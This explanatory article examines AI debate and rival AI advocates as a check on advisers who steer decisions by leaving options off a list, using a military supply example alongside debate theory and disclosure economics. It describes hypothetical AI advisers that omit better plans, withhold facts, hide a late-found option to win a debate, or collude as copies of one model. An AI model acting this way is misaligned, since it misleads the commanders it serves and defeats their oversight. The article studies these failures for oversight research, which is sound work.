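# AI Debate and Opposing Advocates as a Check on One-Sided Sets of Options

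## Steering a choice by leaving options out

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, decides between them. An advocate is any person or AI system that argues for or against an option. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw in a piece of work alone will recognise it once a rival points it out.

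An adviser can steer a decision without saying anything false by choosing which courses of action to show. An opposing AI advocate is most obviously useful against false answers, and it is much less clear that one would correct this kind of steering. Governments and military staffs have long faced the problem, and it has become more pressing as armed forces start to use AI to write the plans from which commanders choose.

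### How the list caps the result

Suppose a commander must get supplies into a town that enemy forces have cut off. Six courses of action are feasible. The table shows how the commander would rate each one, from 0 to 100, with full information. The numbers are illustrative.

| Course of action | Value to the commander | Adviser One's preference | On Adviser One's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated corridor | 80 | third | no |
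| Airlift | 60 | second | no |
| River route | 55 | | no |
| Road convoy | 40 | first | yes |
| Night convoy | 30 | | yes |
| Waiting | 10 | | yes |

Adviser One, an AI planning system, ranks the road convoy first, the airlift second and the corridor third. It lists only the road convoy, the night convoy and waiting. The commander rates all three correctly and picks the road convoy, worth 40. The town gets a plan half as good as the best one available, even though Adviser One did not lie and the commander made no error of reasoning.

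In general terms, let *F* be the set of feasible options, *L* the option set (the options actually put before the judge), and *v*(*x*) the value of option *x* to the judge. A judge who picks the best listed option gets the left-hand side of

$$\max_{x \in L} v(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in F} v(x)$$

and the gap between the two sides is the price of the omission, here 80 − 40 = 40. More careful comparison of the listed options does nothing to close it.

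The adviser's problem is also easy, because it can get its favourite chosen just by filling the rest of the list with options the judge likes less. In the example, only the night convoy and waiting appeal to the judge less than the road convoy, so the road convoy can win on a list of at most three options. A commander who insisted on four would have forced Adviser One to include the river route, the airlift or the corridor. That demand offers real but imperfect protection, because Adviser One could also meet it by splitting the road convoy into a dawn convoy and a dusk convoy.

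All this assumes that the commander does not think of the corridor unprompted, though an experienced officer with an hour to spare might well do so. The assumption becomes more plausible as the gap in knowledge between adviser and judge grows, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where that gap is large.

### False claims, withheld facts and omitted options

An adviser can steer a choice in three ways, which differ in how much they give the judge to check. The first is to make a false claim about a listed option. If Adviser One had listed the airlift, it could have falsely told the commander that shelling had wrecked the town's runway. One reconnaissance photograph would have refuted that claim.

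It could also describe the airlift accurately but withhold a report that the enemy's air defences left the area yesterday. The commander might then rate the airlift at 35 instead of 60 and pick the road convoy again. Every statement is true, but a fact about a listed option is missing. The commander has a fair chance of discovering that fact, since anyone who considers an airlift will ask about air defences.

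The corridor in the original example is an omitted option, a feasible course of action missing from the option set. Because it was left out, the commander has no claim about it to check and no plan to ask questions about.

Withholding facts and omitting options are both one-sided presentation, which means showing only the options or facts that favour the adviser's preferred choice. Omission comes close to lying if Adviser One adds that these are the only three feasible plans, because that claim is false and the commander can hold the adviser to it. This gives the commander a reason to ask an adviser directly whether its list is complete. But the commander can test the answer only by finding the missing option, which was the original difficulty.

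### Padded lists in human staffs

The best-known complaint about such lists comes from Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state. In *Crisis and Confrontation*, one of TIME magazine's extracts from his memoir *White House Years*, he wrote that Cabinet departments exist to develop a preferred policy, not a range of choices. When a department has to offer a choice, it usually puts its favourite in the middle, between "two absurd alternatives" included only to be rejected. He added that a president who knew nothing could satisfy the departments by blindly picking Option Two of any three.

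Kissinger was hardly a neutral witness, since his own office competed with those departments for influence with the president. But officers far below cabinet level describe the same habit. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) drew on experience teaching the Army's planning process to describe staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA [course of action] (with two throwaways)". Chersicla (2023), in *A Lesson from History*, defined a throwaway as a course of action that the planner presumes the boss will not choose. In the U.S. Army's *Developing multiple sustainment courses of action in support of a maneuver plan*, an instructor found that supply planners, whose work is closest to the example of the town, too often presented only one course of action. None of these writers counted cases, so their accounts show that the practice is familiar but not how often it happens.

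A short or padded list of options does not establish bad faith either, since it can come from deference or haste as easily as from an adviser's private agenda. Chersicla gave three reasons for throwaway options: to promote the presenter's own favourite, to save work when the planner thinks the commander has already decided, and lack of time. Brender also describes the temptation to build the plan the commander wanted anyway and dress it up. The commander loses the same 40 points whatever the reason.

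Padding can also go wrong for the adviser, who has to predict what the judge values. Chersicla's example is the Athenian general Nicias, who opposed the invasion of Sicily in 415 BC. When argument failed, he described an enormously expensive expedition, expecting the cost to put the assembly off. The assembly adopted the plan with enthusiasm and sent Nicias as one of the commanders, and he died in Sicily.

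### What Army doctrine asks of a set of plans

The US Army has written rules for this stage of planning. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff reference guide of December 2020, defines a course of action as a broad potential solution to an identified problem and gives five questions for screening one:

- Is it feasible, meaning that available resources are enough for it?
- Is it acceptable, meaning worth the cost or risk?
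- Is it suitable, meaning that it solves the problem and is legal and ethical?
- Is it distinguishable, meaning significantly different from the other solutions?
- Is it complete, from start to finish?

Adviser One's list would do badly on these tests. Waiting fails on suitability because it does not solve the problem. The night convoy arguably fails on distinguishability because it is the road convoy at another hour. Strict screening would therefore remove both, and the commander would see that only one plan was left. If the commander then demanded two more that passed all five tests, the adviser would have to propose plans that used the river, the air or the corridor.

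That demand matters a great deal because the five questions only test plans already on the list and don't check whether an option is missing. The guide lets the commander set the number of plans, and allows for fewer when time is short. The commander can also reject every plan and have the staff start again, or combine parts of their plans into a new one. But combining parts of two convoy plans and a delay can't produce a negotiated corridor, and a cut-off town may not have time for the staff to start again. Kissinger saw the same problem in the formal procedures of the Eisenhower years, when a president who rejected the single agreed recommendation had "no operational alternative".

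Two other passages in the guide come closer to addressing the problem. It suggests that staffs with only vague guidance list every offensive and defensive task and every form of maneuver and defence, then check which of them the terrain and the forces allow. Working through such a list is a good way to avoid forgetting anything on it. But a negotiated corridor is not a form of maneuver, so a staff could follow the advice faithfully and still miss it.

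The guide also separates comparison, in which a commander ranks solutions against each other, from judgement against a benchmark, a fixed standard of what counts as good. A commander who knew that earlier relief operations had achieved something like 70 would see that a best offer of 40 is poor. The guide ranks averaging the listed solutions as the worst way to set a benchmark because it only repeats the comparison. In the example, the average of 40, 30 and 10 is about 27, which makes the road convoy, at 40, look excellent. From a sound benchmark, the commander can infer that a better solution probably exists, but not what it is.

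### How far AI already writes the list

The US Air Force tested AI tools on this task in September 2025, in the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3). Six companies and one in-house team supplied the tools, and the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), the Air Force's own account, reports that the AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's output was viable and tactically valid. Human planners took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

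Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, caution that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had normalised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before its software was given the problem. They also note that the exercise was a two-week sprint, far from a full deployment. The human score came from operators whom the organisers had deliberately taken outside their normal training and given one hour to solve unfamiliar problems, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Breaking Defense, 2026). Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. After the previous trial, DASH-2, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the AI plans would not have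 worked.

The more important limit for omitted options is that the percentages cover only the plans that a tool or a person produced. A list of just the road convoy and the night convoy could score 100% on viability and still leave the commander with only half the achievable value.

Generating plans faster may only partly solve the problem of omitted options. A machine that writes dozens of plans in a minute should leave out less than a tired staff that writes three, and Henley quotes Ohlund to roughly this effect, saying that machines explore many courses of action so that options stay open as the situation develops. But Ohlund's example is a bomber that can approach its target along several routes, each with its own supporting aircraft and risks, and these are all variations on one kind of action. A person or program must also cut the dozens of plans down to the few that a commander has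 time to read, which can also remove an option. The source material can limit the options too. People and tools at DASH 3 worked from about 20 pages of briefing documents, which ranged from the commander's general intent to tables of missiles and jammers with their odds of success. A tool that builds plans from such tables would probably never propose a negotiation, even if it had no preferences.

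As MeriTalk reported, the Pentagon went on to unveil a more ambitious project, Agent Network, on June 25, 2026. Its AI agents are meant to support operational planning and targeting under human supervision. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the work, includes campaign planning in the project's scope. Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and the department promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision, but Adviser One's commander was also in charge of the decision. It is unclear how much of Agent Network works yet. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI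 and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, noted in August that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had said nothing about their status.

A brief search found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of whether, or how often, AI advisers leave good options off their lists. For now, the risk is an inference from the behaviour of human staffs and from experiments on related behaviour. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the experimenters gave an AI agent a user's question and a fixed list of answers, and told it to steer the user away from the best one while appearing neutral. The agent earned 100 points if the user came to prefer a designated option, 50 for either of two others and nothing for the best. The best option stayed on the list, so the experiment concerns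 persuasion among visible options.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It tested assistants that store notes about their users on 20 scenarios involving a choice, and counted the answers that told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With neutral notes, 0 to 3% of answers did this. The behaviour appeared when the notes suggested that the user likes brevity, and was strongest when the experimenters had planted a preference in the notes. Users given such answers lost facts about the options and could not see why the assistant had chosen for them. The experiment did not count options that the assistant never mentioned.

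Adviser One's commander has three plans, each honestly described, and no sign that anything is missing. Suppose the commander brings in a second AI advocate, which has the same intelligence reports but favours a different plan, and rewards it for defeating Adviser One's recommendation. The second advocate might attack the road convoy and argue for the night convoy, which is already on the list, rather than propose the corridor.

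## The debate game and why it should expose a better option

Whether the second advocate names the corridor or settles for the night convoy depends on the rules of the contest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the rules from which most later work on AI debate starts. Their game has five steps:

1. Both AI systems receive a question.
2. Each system states its own answer, and the two answers may be the same.
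3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the answers and statements and decides which system won.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The instruction to the judge can be as loose as picking the side that "said the most useful true thing". The scheme depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this claim as an empirical matter.

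Step 2 matters most for omitted options, because nobody gives the systems a list to choose from. If Adviser One answers "road convoy", its rival can answer "corridor", even if the commander had never thought of one. Irving and colleagues also let each side choose its answer because they did not want to train AI systems to argue for the wrong side, as people in courtrooms and school debates often have to.

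### Alaska, Bali and the corridor

The paper's main example is the question of where to go on holiday. An AI system called Alice answers "Alaska". A person who hears only this answer cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. The commander who hears only about the road convoy is in the same position. Then a second system, Bob, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and the person prefers it.

Now assume that the person can correctly rank any two destinations once someone has named both. If Alice opens with anything short of the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. Alice can therefore be sure of not losing only by opening with the best. An opening answer *x* is safe when

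$$v(x) \ge v(y) \quad \text{for every } y \in F$$

where *F* is again the set of feasible options and *v*(*x*) the value of option *x* to the judge. Bob picks replies from *F*, not from a list that Alice drew up, and this is how the game could close the gap between the two. The judge never has to survey all the destinations in the world, only to compare one pair.

In the supply example, a second advocate can beat the road convoy (40) with the river route (55), the airlift (60) or the corridor (80). Only the corridor beats the airlift, and nothing beats the corridor. The night convoy (30) loses to the road convoy, so a second advocate that knew the alternatives and cared only about winning would never argue for the night convoy.

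But the rival needs only a better option, not the best one. If Adviser One opens with the road convoy, Adviser Two can win with the river route, and the commander gets 55. The commander gets 80 only if Adviser One foresees defeat and opens with the corridor, or if Adviser Two happens to choose it. Requiring both sides to commit to an answer before seeing the other's helps. The corridor is then the only answer that cannot lose, so both sides have a reason to name it.

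The assumption that any two options can be ranked is also strong. Irving and colleagues let a side argue that a question is too hard to settle, for example because Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare as holiday destinations. The other side then has to find an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. A convoy and a negotiation are at least as dissimilar, and an officer trained to judge convoys may be a poor judge of negotiations.

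### From two statements to many

The judge's first ranking may be wrong because an option has a hidden flaw. In the holiday example, Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge would have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport.

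Alice and Bob never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because a debate follows only one path through the tree of possible points and counterpoints. The full tree is far too large to show anyone. The hope is that two strong opponents pick the path that matters. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can still infer that the winner is probably the better player.

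To make this precise, they replaced the human judge with a computer program *H*, which reads the question *q* and the statements *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on to the end, where she wins the verdict. The two-round holiday argument corresponds to the first pair of symbols, meaning that there is a destination that no other destination beats.

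Each extra round lets the same judge settle harder questions. A judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. If one system supplies an answer and its supporting evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check even if they are hard to find. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's size, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in such a debate gives the right answer.

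Their example of counting prime numbers, shown here with small numbers, illustrates how debate lets a judge settle a large claim by checking a small part of it. Say Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Perhaps she says there are four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob points to the false half, and Alice has to split that as well. After two more splits she is claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by three. A billion numbers would take only about 30 splits, and the judge would still check just one number.

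The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies the rules without error. It guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but not that a particular person, such as a tired commander, would be suitable. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

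For omitted options, the most important assumption is hidden in the symbol "for all", which covers every reply Bob could make, including options nobody has thought of. Assuming perfect play therefore means assuming that the rival finds the corridor, which may be the hardest part. The later rounds help with a different problem, judging between two options once both have been proposed.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise the related objection that a system may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. They modelled debaters that have to work out from verdicts how the judge decides. In some cases, two opposed debaters could not learn the right answers, while two cooperating ones could do so with a fixed number of mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, they also found problems that debaters could learn with *d* mistakes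 when the judge was perfect, but on which *k* wrong verdicts led to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. Lechner and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from having learned facts that people have not. That fits the supply example well, since the commander does not know that a corridor is possible.

### An option discovered halfway through

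A side that switches to a better answer during the debate has admitted defeat. In the holiday example, Alice could respond to Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Alice would lose even if Hawaii is the best destination.

The rule keeps debates short, since a losing side could otherwise keep switching answers until time ran out. It does little harm in training, because Alice loses one practice debate and learns to open with Hawaii next time.

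A commander has only one town to supply, though. Suppose Adviser Two opens with the airlift against the road convoy and is winning by 60 to 40. Halfway through, while checking the flight path, it discovers that the enemy would accept a negotiated corridor. Mentioning the corridor would forfeit the debate, so an adviser that cares only about winning keeps quiet, and the commander gets 60 instead of 80. The commander could instead start a new debate whenever an option is raised late, and credit the adviser that found it. This would make the procedure longer and give advisers some temptation to keep proposing options.

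Irving and colleagues found evidence that making players commit to an answer helps the honest one. In their experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that received only those pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge guess wrong. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Part of the difference arises because the judge chose between two digits in the first version and among all ten in the second. The ten possible answers were also fixed from the start, so the debate had no missing answer to expose.

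### Which formats let a missing option in

Researchers use "debate" for several arrangements, most of which don't allow options that aren't already on the list.

| Format | Where the answers come from | How the corridor could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Free-answer debate | Each side picks the answer it will defend | Either side can open with it |
| Assigned-side debate | The organiser fixes two answers and gives one to each side | Only if the organiser already knew of it |
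| Critic | One system proposes an answer and another attacks it | The proposer can choose it; the critic can mention it but does not have to defend it |
| Consultancy | A single system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it | Only if the consultant argues for it or the judge happens to ask |

Labels such as "open debate" can mislead here. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used that name for a format in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. The paper also tested an open form of consultancy. But every question in its experiments came with one right answer and one wrong one, so even the open formats offered only a choice between the two. Such experiments can show whether a judge picks the better of two visible options, but not whether a debater would have produced a third.

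In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave one side more freedom. Their proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agrees or disagrees with it. The critic does not produce a competing solution, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. This works for a computer program, which either passes its tests or doesn't. But an honest critic could inspect the road convoy, find that it would reach the town, and agree without proposing another option.

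The wording of the question therefore matters as much as the format. If the commander asks whether the road convoy will work, the correct answer is yes, and a flawless debate can end without anyone mentioning the corridor. *Unexploitable search* describes the general problem that when many solutions count as correct, a misaligned AI system can choose among them for its own ends. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, found that a debater has similar freedom within its arguments. Even if it has to reach the correct verdict, it can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, small biases in these choices did not change the outcome of the debate, but they conveyed information about an unrelated matter that added up over many rounds. To get any benefit from the two-round argument, the commander has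 to ask which plan is best and count a better plan as a refutation.

### Training a system and making a live decision

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Two systems debate many questions, people judge some of the debates, and the verdicts serve as the reward. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and just give its answer. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), calls debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and warns that training is not guaranteed to reach optimal play.

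If this worked perfectly, the commander would need no second advocate. Adviser One would have lost so many practice debates by proposing inferior plans that it would now propose the corridor first. But the commander would see only one recommendation and have to trust the training behind it.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examined how far such trust could go. They outline an argument that would show that only a limited share of a system's answers are wrong, though they do not think anyone can yet make it convincingly. The argument requires training to continue while the system is in use, and it suits settings where a few mistakes do little damage. It is not enough where a single error could be disastrous, as it could be for a cut-off town, because a low average error rate does not guarantee that this week's plan is sound. For such cases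 they tentatively suggest having the system generate many candidate actions and debating them before it takes any.

That is closer to what this commander has in mind, a debate held before a live decision. It shows the commander both plans and the objections to each. But in theory, debate is only guaranteed to give accurate supervision once training has brought the debaters close to their best play, as Kenton and colleagues point out about their own experiments, which used models without any debate training. That guarantee therefore doesn't cover two ordinary chatbots told to argue. A model that has finished training also gains nothing from winning, so it will search hard for a better plan only if its earlier training or its instructions lead it to.

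### When the truth wins in a simplified debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the game with a deliberately simple model. The world consists of a long list of features, and the right answer depends on some of them. Each side gives an answer and then reveals *N* features, one per turn. The judge updates correctly on every feature, and the side whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Lying about a feature doesn't help a side win, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it.

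In this model, the judge reaches the correct answer if it depends on no more than *N* features, because either side can then reveal everything relevant on its own. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible.

The corridor could easily run into this limit. Suppose it needs the consent of six local leaders and all six have agreed, but Adviser Two has time to establish only five of the consents, while Adviser One talks about other things. If the commander treats each unproven consent as a coin toss and a failed corridor as worthless, the corridor's expected value falls from 80 to 40, no better than the road convoy. If Adviser Two has time for only four, it falls to 20. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. The judge in their model draws no conclusions from silence, though a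 shrewd commander might notice that Adviser One never disputed the sixth consent.

They found two other ways for debate to fail. On some questions, the judge stays undecided, or swings from one side to the other, until a debater reveals the last relevant feature. On others, a dishonest side can stall by raising alarming problems that have good answers, because the honest side needs one or more turns to answer each problem.

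Debate did better when each piece of evidence was independent of the rest, like the pros and cons of a car. Each side then leads with its strongest points, and the judge's remaining error depends only on the difference between what the two sides have left to say. Debate also did better when there was a known limit to how much each further feature could matter. In both cases the judge could get approximately the right answer long before hearing everything. A comparison of two convoys on distance, fuel and escorts roughly fits these conditions, but a plan that needs six separate consents does not, so an unfamiliar option with many parts could lose to a familiar one even when it is better.

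Kovařík and Carey also suggest a check that a commander could use, which is to swap the order in which the sides speak. If the swap changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable way to find the truth.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using an opposing AI advocate against omitted options depends on five premises, all of which must hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third.

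1. Some advocate gains by naming the better option. Winning has to matter more to Adviser Two than any reason it has to avoid the corridor, and it must not be able to win just as easily with the river route.
2. That advocate can find the option. Irving and colleagues want the two sides to be about equally strong, because a much stronger side could tell lies that the other cannot refute, and they suggest using two copies of the same model. Unfortunately, two copies are likely to overlook the same things.
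3. The judge can recognise the option as better. There is some encouragement in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)*, whose title gives its main finding, but correcting a belief is not quite the same as valuing an unfamiliar plan.
4. That recognition survives a long counter-argument. Adviser One will look for the corridor's equivalent of the passport problem, and it may produce an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know to be wrong somewhere although neither can find the faulty step.
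5. The procedure leaves room and time for the option. The rules have to allow answers from outside the original list, including late ones, and somebody has to turn "negotiate a corridor" into a plan that the commander can order before the town runs out of food.

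## When rival advocates reveal withheld facts

The first of the five premises is that some advocate gains by naming the better option. Economists have long studied a simpler version, in which advisers can withhold facts but cannot fake them. In some of their models, the judge learns everything even when the adviser has no rival.

### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose the commander has chosen the road convoy and must decide how many trucks to send. Adviser One has an intelligence report that estimates the share of trucks that will get through, and the commander knows this. The estimate is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, each equally likely. The higher the share the commander expects to get through, the more trucks the commander will send, and Adviser One wants as many sent as possible. It can show the report or withhold it, but it can't forge one.

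If the commander read nothing into silence, they would expect the average of the four figures, 50%. Adviser One would then show a 60% or 80% report and hide the other two. But a commander who works this out will read silence differently, which changes what is worth hiding:

| What the commander takes silence to mean | Reports worth showing | Reports worth hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, 50% on average | 60%, 80% | 20%, 40% |
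| 20% or 40%, 30% on average | 40%, 60%, 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 40%, 60%, 80% | none, since hiding the 20% report gains nothing |

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman and a buyer who decides how much to buy. Let *θ* be the product's quality, *x* the facts the salesman holds and *r*(*x*) what he reports. He could always show everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would:

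$$E[\theta \mid x] \;\le\; E[\theta \mid r(x)]$$

The buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. This means both sides of the inequality have the same average. Since one side is never smaller than the other, the two must always be equal. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

This argument holds only if the adviser gains from every small improvement in the judge's opinion, which may not be true when the judge is choosing between two plans. For example, without the report on air defences, the commander rates the airlift at 35, halfway between 60 if the defences have left and 10 if they haven't. The road convoy, at 40, already wins. Adviser One therefore has no need to show a report that the defences are active, so its silence doesn't reveal that they have gone. The commander could draw that conclusion if Adviser One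 routinely showed every helpful report, but nothing forces Adviser One to do so.

### When the judge does not know what to ask about

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also tell when the salesman is holding something back. This in effect lets the salesman prove that he has reported everything he knows, which real advisers can seldom do.

Now suppose, in the truck example, that there is only a 50% chance that Adviser One has a report. Adviser One may then be silent because there is nothing to reveal. If Adviser One hides the 20% and 40% reports, a commander who hears nothing should expect about 43%, because two thirds of silences come from having no report (50% on average) and one third from hiding a bad one (30% on average). A 40% report is below that estimate and so still worth hiding, which means unravelling stops halfway.

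The less likely the commander thinks it is that a report exists, the closer their estimate stays to the original 50% when an adviser is silent. The commander hasn't thought of negotiating a corridor at all, so they don't suspect Adviser One of hiding a report about such talks. *Strategic Argumentation* describes a patient in a similar position, who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from a particular treatment.

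A commander could assume that advisers usually leave something out. That assumption helps with withheld facts, because the commander can send fewer trucks when advisers are suspiciously silent about the road. It helps much less with an omitted option, because a commander who only suspects that some better plan exists doesn't know to order a negotiated corridor.

### Which conflicts of interest are enough

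A rival advocate could reveal facts that a judge's suspicion alone can't uncover. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, as the commander counting trucks is. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less sophistication or prior knowledge. In other settings the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

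An "unsophisticated" judge here is simply one who learns a fact only when somebody presents it and infers nothing from silence, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate the condition in *Competition in Persuasion*, advisers are sufficiently opposed if, whatever the true state of the world, at least one of them wants the judge to know it. Full revelation is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no adviser would gain by changing only its own behaviour.

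When each of two options has an informed advocate, opposition protects the decision almost automatically. The commander only has to read what the advisers hand over and doesn't have to suspect anyone. If the air defences have left, Adviser Two, the airlift's advocate, shows the report, and the commander's rating of the airlift rises from 35 to 60. If the defences are still there, the commander rightly rejects the airlift with or without proof.

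The guarantee no longer holds when there is a third option. Suppose Adviser Two ranks the airlift first, the road convoy second and the corridor third. The two advisers disagree about whether the airlift or the convoy is better, but both rank the corridor last, so neither gains by mentioning it. The commander needs an adviser that prefers the corridor to whatever would otherwise be chosen, and Adviser Two doesn't, even though it opposes the road convoy.

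If there is such an adviser, it may not have to say much. Once it mentions talks, the commander can ask both advisers what they know about them and can again learn from their silence. Adviser One would show any report that the enemy refuses to negotiate, so its silence suggests it has none. This is an inference from the models above, which start with a judge who already knows the possibilities, but it suggests that naming an option can help a judge a lot even before anyone has made the full case for it.

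The evidence still has to be hard to fake. Vaccari (2023) describes the favourable case, where the advisers are well informed and misreporting is too burdensome to be worthwhile. An AI system that can write a convincing false report in seconds doesn't fit this case unless the commander can check the report with its supposed issuer.

### When competition cannot reduce information

Competing advisers sometimes reveal less than cooperating ones. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if its chance of being highly effective is above 50%. Each company decides whether to let patients learn how well its drug would work for them. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from each company, with Company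 1 first.

| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. Most patients who learn the truth about a drug find that it won't work well for them, and those who always buy something then switch to the rival. So patients learn nothing, and each company sells to 25% of them. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, both would reveal and each would sell to 34%.

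If each company can also test the other's drug, each would reveal its rival's results, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. This gives the commander a reason to let Adviser Two investigate the road convoy and Adviser One investigate the airlift, instead of having each report only on their own plan.

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalized this into a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if, whatever the other advisers do, any single adviser can bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative. They proved that competition never produces a less informative outcome than collusion, regardless of what the advisers want, if and only if this condition holds.

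Half of the proof is short. Collusion picks the outcome with the highest total payoff for the advisers. Suppose competition led to a strictly less informative outcome than collusion. At least one adviser would then do better under the collusive outcome, and by the condition it could bring that outcome about alone by revealing more. It would do so, so the less informative outcome can't be stable. The other advisers can't stop it, because they can't remove information that it gives the judge.

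Under the same condition, and if all advisers have access to the same tests, adding advisers or making their interests less aligned can't reduce what the judge learns in the least informative equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee that competition is more informative than collusion, since each might reveal something that the other leaves out.

Collusion is a realistic worry when both AI advisers are copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggested they might be. If each copy can investigate everything, the theorem implies that colluding advisers would reveal no more information than competing ones, and may well reveal less.

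Stronger results hold when one adviser's gain is another's loss, as in AI debate. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that full revelation is then the only equilibrium under fairly mild conditions on the advisers' payoffs, even if advisers see their test results privately and choose which to report. Their advisers can run any test, including one whose errors match those of a rival's test. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that independent tests are typically enough for full revelation. The result can hold even if each adviser has only one kind of test, as long as it can repeat that test as often as it wants. The result fails when the set of tests is very limited, and competition can then reduce what the judge learns.

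Three of Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumptions fit AI debate badly. They assume that tests use no resources. They also assume that the judge can process everything, so an adviser can't hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. Finally, they assume that all the advisers act at once, whereas debaters take turns. When advisers take turns, one may withhold a helpful fact because revealing it would prompt the other side to reveal something more damaging.

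Omitted options are a harder problem than withheld facts. The judge in these models starts with a probability for every possible state of the world, and full revelation means the judge learns which state is true. But a commander who has never considered negotiating has no starting probability that it would work.

### How a second adviser can cause more silence

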